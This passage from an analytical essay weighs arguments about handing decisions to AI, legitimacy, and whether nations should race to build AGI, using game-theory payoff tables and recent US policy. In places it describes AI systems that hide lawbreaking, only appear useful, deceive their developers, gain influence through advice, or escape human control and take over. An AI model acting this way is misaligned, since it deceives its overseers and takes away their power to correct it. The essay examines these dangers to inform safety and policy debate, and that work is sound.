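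Hendrycks argues that competition could produce such systems even if no developer wanted them. Natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies adapt them to different jobs, build new ones from old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Suppose one company tells its system never to break the law, and a rival tells its system only not to get caught breaking it. The rival's system has more options and will tend to earn more, so other companies copy it.

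But selection doesn't always favour bad behaviour. Customers leave companies that cheat them, and courts fine companies that break the law, so a system can also spread by being honest. Hendrycks accepts that useful systems will spread, but adds that systems that only appear useful may spread too. Which systems spread then depends largely on whether people can tell the difference, a skill they would lose as they stopped checking.

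Some writers think the danger from misaligned AGI is exaggerated. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents often cooperate or avoid each other, and that even a misaligned AGI would probably not subjugate or eradicate humans. But this argument relies on cases where each agent is powerful, so it is less reassuring if people have already handed over most of what made them worth cooperating with. Yampolskiy, by contrast, argues that advanced AI can never be fully controlled, and that partial safety isn't enough when human survival is at stake. But people have never fully controlled governments or armies either, so the impossibility of perfect control doesn't establish how large the remaining risk would be.

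If researchers solved alignment and every developer used the solution, the argument from misalignment would no longer apply. If only some developers used it, Hendrycks's worry about selection would remain. The concern about the gradual erosion of authority would remain in either case, because it does not depend on systems being misaligned.

An AI aligned with its user should object if she is about to delegate so much that she would later regret it, but competition may still push her to do it. If an honest adviser told the supermarket chain that it would miss its buyers in ten years, but that competitors would bankrupt it in three if it kept them, the chain would take the warning seriously and dismiss them anyway. Advice would help more if the advisers of all the chains could negotiate an agreement that each chain would keep. Kulveit and colleagues hope for something like this when they propose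 better tools for collective bargaining and AI delegates that represent people faithfully.

Relying on an AI adviser is also a kind of delegation. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses how a person can lose control to a system that only gives advice, if that advice changes how much influence the system has. Aguirre adds that a person who cannot follow the reasoning of a far more capable adviser cannot tell whether it could have argued just as convincingly for the opposite choice.

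### Accountability and legitimacy

When a minister makes a disastrous decision, parliament can question her, a court may overturn it and voters can remove her. Kulveit and colleagues worry that an AI system's decisions could be too complex for people to review without AI. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses philosophers' work on "meaningful human control", which sets two conditions. "Tracking" means that the system responds to people's reasons and not merely to their signals, and "tracing" means that at least one person understands the system well enough to answer for what it does. Neither condition is met when an official approves everything without reading it, even though the system responds to every click.

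Solving alignment would remove part of this problem. An aligned AGI could explain each decision truthfully, answer as many questions as people asked, and show what it would have decided if one fact had been different, which few ministers could do. But someone else would still have to answer for its mistakes, so the argument from accountability supports naming a responsible person or company for every important decision, not having people make all of those decisions. Accountability can also be a competitive disadvantage, because a system that must keep its reasoning simple enough for people to follow may lose to one that needn't, unless both must follow the same rule.

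A decision can be correct but still illegitimate if whoever made it had no right to. If a wise stranger planned your career without asking you, you could object even if the plan was excellent. The same idea in politics is that people who must live under a law should have a share in making it. *The Veto Variable* quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, who feared a mild power that would provide for its citizens but "keep them in perpetual childhood". A benevolent AGI that ran a country well might fit his description better than any government he knew.

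This argument applies even if the AI is aligned, and good performance may strengthen it, since people have less occasion to practise governing themselves when the system governs well. *Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI*, a short and admittedly hasty post, calls the creation of superintelligent agents a likely existential catastrophe even if they are aligned, because its author values human autonomy so highly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises Bales's distinction between AI systems dominating people, leaving them unable to obtain what they want, and disenfranchising them by playing the key role in determining humanity's future. Aligned systems could avoid the first two and still disenfranchise people.

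Voters can choose to delegate decisions. Elected legislatures already give independent central banks the power to set interest rates, and most people regard this as legitimate because the legislature could take the power back. By the same standard, an elected government could legitimately hand many decisions to an AGI. Legitimacy becomes a serious objection when the electorate can no longer reverse the handover. Voters might approve even an irreversible handover in a referendum, but it would bind people who were too young to vote or not yet born.

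Putting legitimacy first means accepting some worse decisions. Few people would insist that a person choose the dose of an anaesthetic if a machine made fewer fatal mistakes, but many more would insist that a person decide who goes to prison. There is no agreed way to determine how many extra mistakes are acceptable in order to keep a decision with a person.

### Can the law keep some decisions for people?

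A legislature could forbid AI to make certain decisions. Bernardi and colleagues discuss rules that require human oversight of high-stakes choices, such as a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2023 to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself. Kulveit and colleagues support limits on AI autonomy and on what AI systems may own, but expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. If only some countries have such rules, the countries whose people have the least power may end up with the strongest economies.

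Aguirre doubts that ordinary regulation would stop people from letting AI run their companies. He would prefer that nobody build AGI, and he wants governments to cap the computing power that developers can use. People would still have "tool AI", which could be very capable as long as it did not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

Competition makes some decisions harder than others to reserve for people by law. A rule that every supermarket must keep trained buyers costs all the chains in a country about the same, so it gives none an advantage over the others, although a foreign online shop might gain one by avoiding the rule. A country can also insist on human judges, because slower trials give its rivals little advantage. Missile defence is much harder to reserve, since a missile could land before a person decides. The decision to launch nuclear weapons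 looks similar but is easier to reserve if a country's submarines could survive an attack, because the country can then wait before it retaliates.

The wording of the law also matters. If it only requires human approval, a company could comply by hiring someone to click a button. A law that also guaranteed that person the time, training and freedom to refuse would cost more to follow, which would give companies and countries a stronger reason to avoid it.

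## The case for reaching AGI first

A country that keeps its human judges loses little if its neighbours replace theirs with AI. People who favour a race to AGI think a country would lose far more by holding back on AGI itself, because if it came second it might lose the power to decide anything important. Many of them want their own side to build AGI first because they consider it very dangerous.

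### Four assumptions

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing to build AGI, but they identify four assumptions behind the case for it. These are that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that it matters greatly who gets that advantage, and that others are racing or will. *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, is one of the best-known defences of all four and has reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington.

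The claim that AGI is feasible soon has become easier to believe since Aschenbrenner wrote, and a government doesn't have to be sure of it to act. Ministers have reason to prepare now if they see a one-in-four chance of AGI within five years and think that coming second could end the country's independence. A government that expected AGI in 2080 could leave the problem to its successors.

The argument that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage starts with labour. AGI could do most or all human work, and its owner could run as many copies as it had computers for. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, some of them on weapons. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, in prepared defences, but the American-led coalition had weapons some 20 to 30 years more advanced.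 The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Its advantage came from better versions of familiar equipment, such as guided bombs and tank sights that worked in a sandstorm. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce an equally one-sided war, because AI would get through decades of military research in that time. Iraq had no nuclear deterrent, but he expects such a lead to defeat even that. Many experts think nuclear deterrence would survive.

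Most advocates fear that China would gain the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Aschenbrenner argues more generally that any dictatorship with superintelligence might never end, because its robot police would never disobey. He says he defends democracy because he doesn't know which values are right, and a democracy can find out that it was wrong and change course.

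This argument doesn't require proof that American values are the best. But an elected government with an obedient robot army could also crush its opponents, and Aschenbrenner admits that anyone would find the temptation hard to resist. He hopes the American constitution would hold. So whether it matters who wins depends partly on how well a democracy's courts and elections would hold up after it won the race.

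Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also separate national interest from morality. An American may want the United States to win because she lives there, but a Kenyan would need a different reason, such as evidence that the United States would interfere less with other countries than China would.

The assumption that others are racing, or will, is largely a forecast. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected China's leaders to start an all-out effort when they saw how much money AI was earning and how much work it could do, though he didn't claim they had already started. He thought they could catch up because China had added roughly as much electricity capacity over the previous decade as the United States has in total, and because American companies guarded their research so badly that spies could take it. He thought the United States should plan for a full Chinese effort before there was proof of one.

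### Reasons to hurry

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add three arguments that strengthen the case for racing. One is that AGI could bring large benefits, and people would get them earlier. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If AGI would halve that number, each year of delay would mean five million more deaths. This is a serious consideration, but it isn't decisive on its own. With eight billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it also reduced the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than one in 1,600, even without counting future generations. The benefits are also more a reason to build AGI soon than to build it first, since a cancer patient in Ohio would benefit just as much from a cure developed in Shanghai, as long as she could get it.

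Another argument is that safety research needs advanced models. Researchers can learn only so much from weaker models about how a system with superhuman abilities behaves, because a method that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one. Advanced models could also do some of the research themselves, as OpenAI once planned. If most progress in alignment depends on progress in AI, slowing AI would also slow alignment research, and a government that delayed AGI by two years would gain much less safety than it hoped.

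The third reason is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, which would mean that AGI is closer than it looks and that a small lead could soon become a large one. Aschenbrenner thinks AI might then go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months. A country that expects this can't safely wait to see how AGI works out for others, because by then it might be unable to catch up.

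### Why racing looks like the best choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the pro-racing view as a game between two sides, A and B, each of which either races or refrains. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B refrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A races alone, it can expect to dominate B, which is worth 4 to A. If both refrain, AGI arrives more slowly and neither dominates the other, which is worth 3 to each. If both race, both face the dangers of haste and neither can be sure of winning, so each gets 2. A side that refrains while the other races gets 0, the worst result.

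If B refrains, A gets 3 by refraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by refraining and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, so racing is A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by refraining. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. The result is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing only its own choice, since a country that stopped racing by itself would fall from 2 to 0.

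Uncertainty about the rival doesn't help. If A thinks that B will race with probability *q*, then:

- racing is worth 4(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 4 − 2*q*
- refraining is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 0*q* = 3 − 3*q*

A's expected payoff is higher from racing than from refraining by 1 + *q*, which is positive even when A is certain that B will refrain. The two philosophers warn against reading much into the exact numbers. Any payoffs ranked in the same order would make racing dominant.

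That order rests on two motives. A prefers 2 to 0 because it fears being dominated, and 4 to 3 because it wants to dominate. Advocates of racing usually appeal to the fear. A country that felt only the fear would have no reason to prefer dominating B to a world in which nobody dominates, so it would refrain if it were confident that B would too. Its decision therefore depends on whether B is really racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that the payoffs in the table are wrong.

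### A lead as room for caution

Each side in this game does best by breaking a promise to refrain, so the promise is worthless unless something enforces it. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty on superintelligence would fail for a similar reason. When the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so a side that secretly built a few hundred more would have gained little. But if a few months' lead in AI brings total dominance, a side could gain that dominance by cheating. The governments most likely to take the dangers seriously would also be the ones that understood how much they could gain by cheating.

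Aschenbrenner therefore looks for safety in a large lead. Suppose that halfway through an intelligence explosion, a developer finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it, and needs six months to investigate. With a two-year lead over its rival, it could stop to investigate and still be eighteen months ahead, but with a two-month lead it would end up four months behind, so it would probably carry on without investigating. Aschenbrenner calls using up part of a lead like this being able to "cash in" some of it. Once its victory was clear, the United States could offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits, in return for rules that stop superintelligence from spreading.

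Probably the best argument for racing that a person worried about safety could accept is that whoever gets ahead now can use the lead to be more careful later. This works only if the leader does slow down. A government that believes a few months could decide everything will find it hard to give up six months, even from a twenty-four-month lead.

### The race in American policy

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended that the United States race to acquire AGI. Its top recommendation was a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Commission's twelve members approved the report unanimously. They wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give the equipment these companies need a "DX rating",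 which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The Commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a definition closer to that of superintelligence.

The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the evidence behind the proposal "threadbare". Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, gave Axios (2025) his reasoning a few months later, saying that the United States should assume China might surprise it at any time and shouldn't rely on American intelligence agencies to discover that China had moved ahead. This is sensible advice about being prepared but a weaker reason to race, because it would justify racing against any capable country, whatever the evidence about its plans.

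Axios also asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken accepted there were risks to confront, but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one. That addresses the fear of a hostile rival but not the fear of losing control, since an AGI that obeys nobody is about as dangerous whichever government paid for it. A year later, the Commission put a new federal body for economic statecraft at the top of its list of recommendations, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

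In July 2025, President Trump's White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which has "Winning the Race" in its title. In his opening statement, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", but he doesn't mention AGI. The White House also wanted other countries to adopt American AI systems, hardware and standards, so the plan was about a broader rivalry than a race to AGI.

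By the autumn of 2026, the race was to build superintelligence. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers slow down together, and the heads of other AI companies supported him. Trump and his allies dismissed their worries as overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a post quoted in LBC's *Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark warns of 'exponential' threat of AI*. When a reporter asked whether he worried that AI could cause human extinction, he said he didn't and that his concern was the "very bad position" the country would be in if it failed to win, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The Big Problem With Slowing Down AI*.

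Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has made the official case in more detail. In an interview on 30 September, he rejected a pause, called superintelligence a national security issue, and argued that it would be unsound to back away while other countries kept developing it (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Days later, Trump put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a new group that coordinates federal work on advanced AI. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that its purpose was to ensure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Who is Jay Clayton*). Later in October, he named Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors alongside China and said, "We need to stay ahead of them" (Asianet Newsable, *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*). In November,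 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States led the world in superintelligence and would not allow any "globalist regulation" of it (The Daily Jagran, 2026).

These officials acknowledge that there are risks. Trump said in Shenzhen that the technology had "some bad elements" and needed careful management. Clayton compared it to aviation, where the United States promoted flying and safety at the same time. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and the industry corrected the fault, so the comparison is fair for many of AI's dangers but not for an accident that leaves nobody able to correct the fault.

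The argument for reaching AGI first favours slowing rivals as well as hurrying at home, but American policy has not consistently done both. David Sacks, who was Trump's chief AI adviser until March 2026, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, points out that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on foreign sales by Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, defended selling chips to China as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That may be right, but market share is an odd priority for anyone who thinks a few months could decide who rules the world.

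Companies have appealed to both aims. In March 2025 letters to the administration, OpenAI argued for allowing training on copyrighted material, which would speed up American developers, and Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports, which would slow Chinese ones. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) describes both letters.

### If AGI is coming anyway

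OpenAI and Anthropic began with a different fear, that somebody careless would build AGI. In 2015, when Google was well ahead in AI research, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, with safety as its stated purpose. Anthropic calls its position a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier.

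The argument is that people who take the dangers of AGI seriously should build it themselves, even though they would prefer that nobody did so yet. They reason that somebody will build it whether or not they do, that whoever builds it will have a large influence on how safe it is, and that they would be more careful than the people who would otherwise build it. They would also get access to the most advanced models for their safety research, and governments would be more likely to listen to them.

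Someone who holds this view should help a more careful developer that is ahead rather than try to beat it. OpenAI accepted this in its 2018 charter, which promised that it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and assist it instead. But the promise only has an effect if OpenAI's leaders judge a competitor to be careful enough, and people who founded a company because they distrusted its competitors are unlikely to do so.

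The first step is true for any single company. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its competitors would carry on. Sacks has argued that companies worried about their unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that his company had slowed down several times and that one company's restraint doesn't relieve the pressure on the rest, according to KMUW's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). He didn't say when Anthropic had slowed down or by how much. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, likewise suggests that competing incentives could prevent a slowdown that the companies' leaders want.

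The first step of the argument is much weaker when applied to the leading companies as a group. AGI is coming soon largely because they are building it, and each company points to the others as proof that it can't be stopped. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, has urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

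A hypothetical example shows how well-meaning founders can produce the race they feared. One developer is working on AGI, with a 20% chance of losing control of it. Each group that considers starting another company believes its own risk would be 10% and every existing developer's is 20%. All developers are equally likely to finish first. Each new company adds 2 percentage points to every developer's risk because they all hurry more, and the founders know this.

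With *n* developers already at work, the next group expects its care to reduce the overall risk by 10/(*n* + 1) points and the extra hurry to raise it by 2. The second company's founders therefore expect a net reduction of 3 points and go ahead. The founders of the third and fourth also expect a net reduction and go ahead, but a fifth group would expect none.

| Number of developers | Change the newest founders expect | Overall risk if newcomers are as careful as they believe | Overall risk if newcomers are no more careful than the first developer |
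|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | −3 points | 17% | 22% |
| 3 | −1.3 points | 17.3% | 24% |
| 4 | −0.5 points | 18.5% | 26% |

If the newcomers overestimate their own care, every new company raises the risk. Even if each is as careful as it believes, only the second company lowers it. The third and fourth raise it, because their founders wrongly assume that the existing companies are careless. The result is four companies racing instead of one, even though every founder acts in good faith and considers the danger of making the others hurry.

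The result depends on the numbers assumed. If each new company added only half a point of risk, all three would have been worth founding, provided they were as careful as they believed. Founders are badly placed to judge their own caution, since the people who start such companies tend to be the most confident in it. Outsiders can't easily check it either. Eleven years after OpenAI's founders first decided that AGI would be safer with them, Clark told his interviewer, "We don't have a third party that can validate what we're saying."

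## The case against racing

Many opponents of racing agree that it would be terrible for a hostile country to have the only AGI, but they object that a race would endanger everyone, including the country most likely to win it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this case from national self-interest alone. They first grant all four assumptions behind the race, then give three arguments that racing is worse for a country than its supporters admit.

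### Dangers that alignment leaves in place

Supporters of racing often hope that researchers will solve alignment in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this would remove only one of five possible catastrophes, a takeover by misaligned AGI. The other four could happen even if every system did what its user wanted:

- A person or group uses an obedient AGI to seize power and then abuses it.
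- A country attacks a rival to stop it from getting AGI first.
- Rapid changes disrupt one institution after another, such as banks, then elections, then food supplies, until society can't recover.
- People gradually hand over so many decisions that they no longer determine the outcome.

The five dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one has little reason to reject the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that each had an independent 5% chance. The chance of at least one happening would be about 23%, and a perfect solution to alignment would remove one danger but lower the total only to about 19%. In reality, the dangers are not independent. Aligned AGI could help people guard against the other four, but it would also be a more dependable tool for a would-be dictator.

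Winning the race wouldn't end the danger either. A country might control its first AGI but lose control of a more powerful successor, or keep its systems away from criminals for ten years and then fail.

### Safeguards that take time

The second argument is that many safeguards depend on social processes that people can't speed up much. If a country needs four years to debate, pass and learn to enforce a law on who may operate an AGI, the law will be ready two years early if AGI arrives in six years, but a year late if a race brings AGI in three. Racing also encourages secrecy, so legislators know less about what they are regulating. AI could speed up some of this work, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence that language models can improve political deliberation. But people would still have to argue, vote and come to trust the result.

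Their third argument is that safety research is of little use to a developer that can't stop. They use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer knows how to handle everything it has built. For example, a developer that can safely handle systems up to level 6 might learn from tests that its next system will be at level 7. The warning is valuable if the developer can wait for its safety methods to catch up. If it will release the system anyway because a rival is a month behind, it learns mainly that it is in danger. Much safety research, such as tests for dangerous abilities or hidden aims, produces warnings of this kind. A hurried developer could still use them to decide where to add safeguards, so the research would keep some value.

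If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers who would have had twelve months to study a model before its successor arrived will have only six. This weakens the claim that rapid progress helps safety research. Researchers would get advanced models sooner, but they would have done less work on the earlier, weaker ones.

AI might make up the lost time if companies used enough of it for safety work. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its project on automated alignment research. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the company never kept the promise.

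### The revised payoffs

Because of these dangers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a race between both sides from 2 to 1. A's payoff again comes first in each cell:

| | B refrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is still A's dominant strategy despite the extra danger. If B refrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by refraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by refraining. Racing therefore leaves A 1 better off however likely B is to race. The extra danger makes the race worse for both sides but gives neither a reason to stop racing.

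With these payoffs, the case against racing depends on the claim that one side's choice affects the other's. The argument from dominance compares A's options while holding B's choice fixed, but B may be watching what A does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races persuades its rival that it must race too. A country that holds back can try to influence its rival, for instance by offering an agreement. They think no rival is certain to race regardless of what the other country does, so they take no position on how to deal with such a rival.

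Suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will race if A does, but only a 40% chance if A refrains. Then:

- racing is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3
- refraining is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8

A should refrain. With the revised payoffs, restraint is better whenever it lowers the chance that B races by more than 33 percentage points. At the original value of 2 for a shared race, racing would be worth 2.2, and A should race instead. But if A's restraint lowered the chance only from 90% to 70%, A should race even with the revised payoffs. So a government needs to know how much influence it has over its rival, which is hard to measure before it has tried.

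### If a shared race is worse than losing

In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, but they leave this out of their tables. Including it could change the game. Suppose a shared race is worth −1 to each side:

| | B refrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | −1, −1 |

If B refrains, A still does best by racing. But if B races, A gets 0 by refraining and −1 by racing, so it does better to refrain. Neither choice is therefore dominant. Game theorists call this game "chicken", after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If each side makes a definite choice, the game has two Nash equilibria, each with one side racing and the other refraining.

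Chicken offers limited reassurance, because each side gains by convincing the other that it will race no matter what. If B races with probability *q*, racing is worth 4 − 5*q* to A and refraining is worth 3 − 3*q*, so A should race if *q* is below one half and refrain if it is above. To convince the other side, a government might sign ten-year contracts that it can't cancel, like a driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. If both governments commit in this way, both race and both get −1. A supporter of racing could accept these payoffs and conclude that the United States should commit itself first.

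Whether a shared race is worse than losing depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Suppose each side values its own victory at 4, its rival's victory at 0, and a shared race at 2 unless it ends in catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the shared race is worse than losing on average only if a catastrophe counts as worse than −8, which is twice as far below losing as winning is above it. If the chance is 5%, a catastrophe has to count as worse than −38.

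*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed model and assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe when a state races. It finds that a state that considers loss of control bad enough should pause even if its rival doesn't.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. They accept two assumptions without defending them. One is that whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments know this, act rationally and care most about their own survival.

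On these assumptions, each government expects to lose its security when its rival finishes, so it has a strong reason to attack before then. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do. But then China isn't racing to build it, and the United States has nobody to beat.
- The United States hides how far it has got. But China could watch its data centres, electricity use, supply chains and researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to Soviet spies.
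- China thinks it might win, and so prefers racing to attacking. But then the race is close, and the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

A larger lead gives the rival more reason to attack, which is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's hope of using a large lead to be careful. Espionage creates a similar difficulty. If Chinese spies can steal American models, American spending advances China's programme. If they can't, China has more reason to use force.

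The first condition does not cover the case where China is not racing now but might start in three years. In that case, the United States might hope to finish before China took superintelligence seriously. This would work only if China did not notice American progress, but Aschenbrenner himself expected the visible success of AI to provoke an all-out Chinese effort.

If AGI would give its developer a decisive advantage, loss of control also becomes more likely. To gain that advantage, a developer has to pull far ahead before its rivals can copy, steal or sabotage its work. Its systems must therefore improve very quickly, which gives safety methods little time to catch up. Losing control would also be more dangerous if the system could defeat every army. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

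Opponents of racing also see a danger inside the winning country. If the United States won, whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over China, and could stage a coup much more easily. Developers could build the system to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should, but somebody would have to decide which orders were illegal. A secret, hurried project would give courts and legislators little chance to take part in that decision.

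Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to refrain as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If one side thinks the other will refrain with probability *p*, refraining is worth 10*p* to it and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so it needs very little trust to refrain, since refraining is better whenever *p* is above one in nine.

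Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the benefits of cooperation and doubt that a side racing alone would come to dominate, so their final table has the same structure. With their numbers, A should refrain from racing if *p* is above one in three.

Both results depend on governments ranking victory below mutual restraint. Some may not, since a leader might expect superintelligence to increase his own power even if it made his citizens less safe. A government that ranked victory first would again face a prisoner's dilemma or a game of chicken.

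### Losing the race, or losing control

Rendall and colleagues warn that a country in the race could be overtaken, start a war or lose control of what it builds. Supporters of racing easily forget the danger of being overtaken. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. If China isn't yet racing, which is disputed, American haste could also create the competitor the United States fears.

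The race to build AGI differs from earlier races because developers could lose control of what they build. In the nuclear arms race, neither side had to worry that its missiles would choose their own targets. Rendall and colleagues stress that a superintelligence could harm people without being hostile to them. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who floods an anthill by building a hydroelectric dam. They also cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

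Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that supporters of racing tacitly assume that the state that builds AGI will be able to control it. If it can't, winning the race brings no power over anyone. The evidence doesn't settle whether control is possible. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking by misaligned AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat at all. A government can take the danger seriously without being certain of it, but the size of the risk matters a great deal to someone who also fears conquest.

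### How a race could lead to war

The most direct route to war is a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming too strong. Suppose China could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, but learned that an American system was improving every week and expected it to be able to disarm China within a year. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a government in this position might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited. They cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which countries that fell behind regularly went to war.

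Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a country bombing a nuclear power over a computer project that looks harmless. The United States didn't bomb the Soviet nuclear programme in the late 1940s, even though it had the only atomic bombs.

But governments have risked nuclear war to prevent a shift in power. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. Rendall and colleagues think governments would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. They object that Aschenbrenner seems to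 assume the United States could avoid a Chinese attack during this period.

A race could also make existing nuclear weapons more dangerous. AI might find the submarines and mobile launchers that a country relies on to retaliate, and better missile defences might shoot down any missiles that survived. If a country has 100 hidden missiles, and its rival can destroy 95 and intercept four more, only one gets through. The country then has reason to launch at the first sign of an attack, which may be a false alarm.

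Some experts are less worried. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countries could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They add that AGI might make nuclear forces easier to protect in some respects. But a government that feared losing its ability to retaliate could be quick to fire in a crisis even if it was mistaken, so Fearon's countermeasures would have to work and governments would have to believe that they did.

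Governments would also find it harder to judge who was stronger. They can count aircraft and missiles, but they have to rely on imprecise tests to measure an AI model's abilities. One side might also have secretly broken into the other's military computers. Both could then enter a crisis expecting to win.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI-controlled drones could cause havoc without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, so neither side would know which attack might bring nuclear retaliation. Taiwan is an obvious place for a crisis to begin because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a confrontation over the island more likely to turn into war.

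### If only one side holds back

Supporters of racing have a good reply to these arguments. If the United States stops alone, China could still lose control of an AGI and harm everyone. If China keeps control, it gains the advantage that the United States gave up. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a supporter of racing who wrote, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

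Katzke and Futerman accept that a rational state could build superintelligence despite the risk of losing control of it. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds the system. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control. It therefore builds the system, preferring a 10% chance of an outcome that bad to a 20% chance.

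The answer can change if extinction is worse than domination. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control of anything it built. If the United States refrains, the chance of extinction is 2% and the chance of domination is 18%. If it builds the system, the chance of extinction is 10%. It should refrain if it considers extinction more than 2.25 times as bad as domination.

People have disagreed sharply about such comparisons. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

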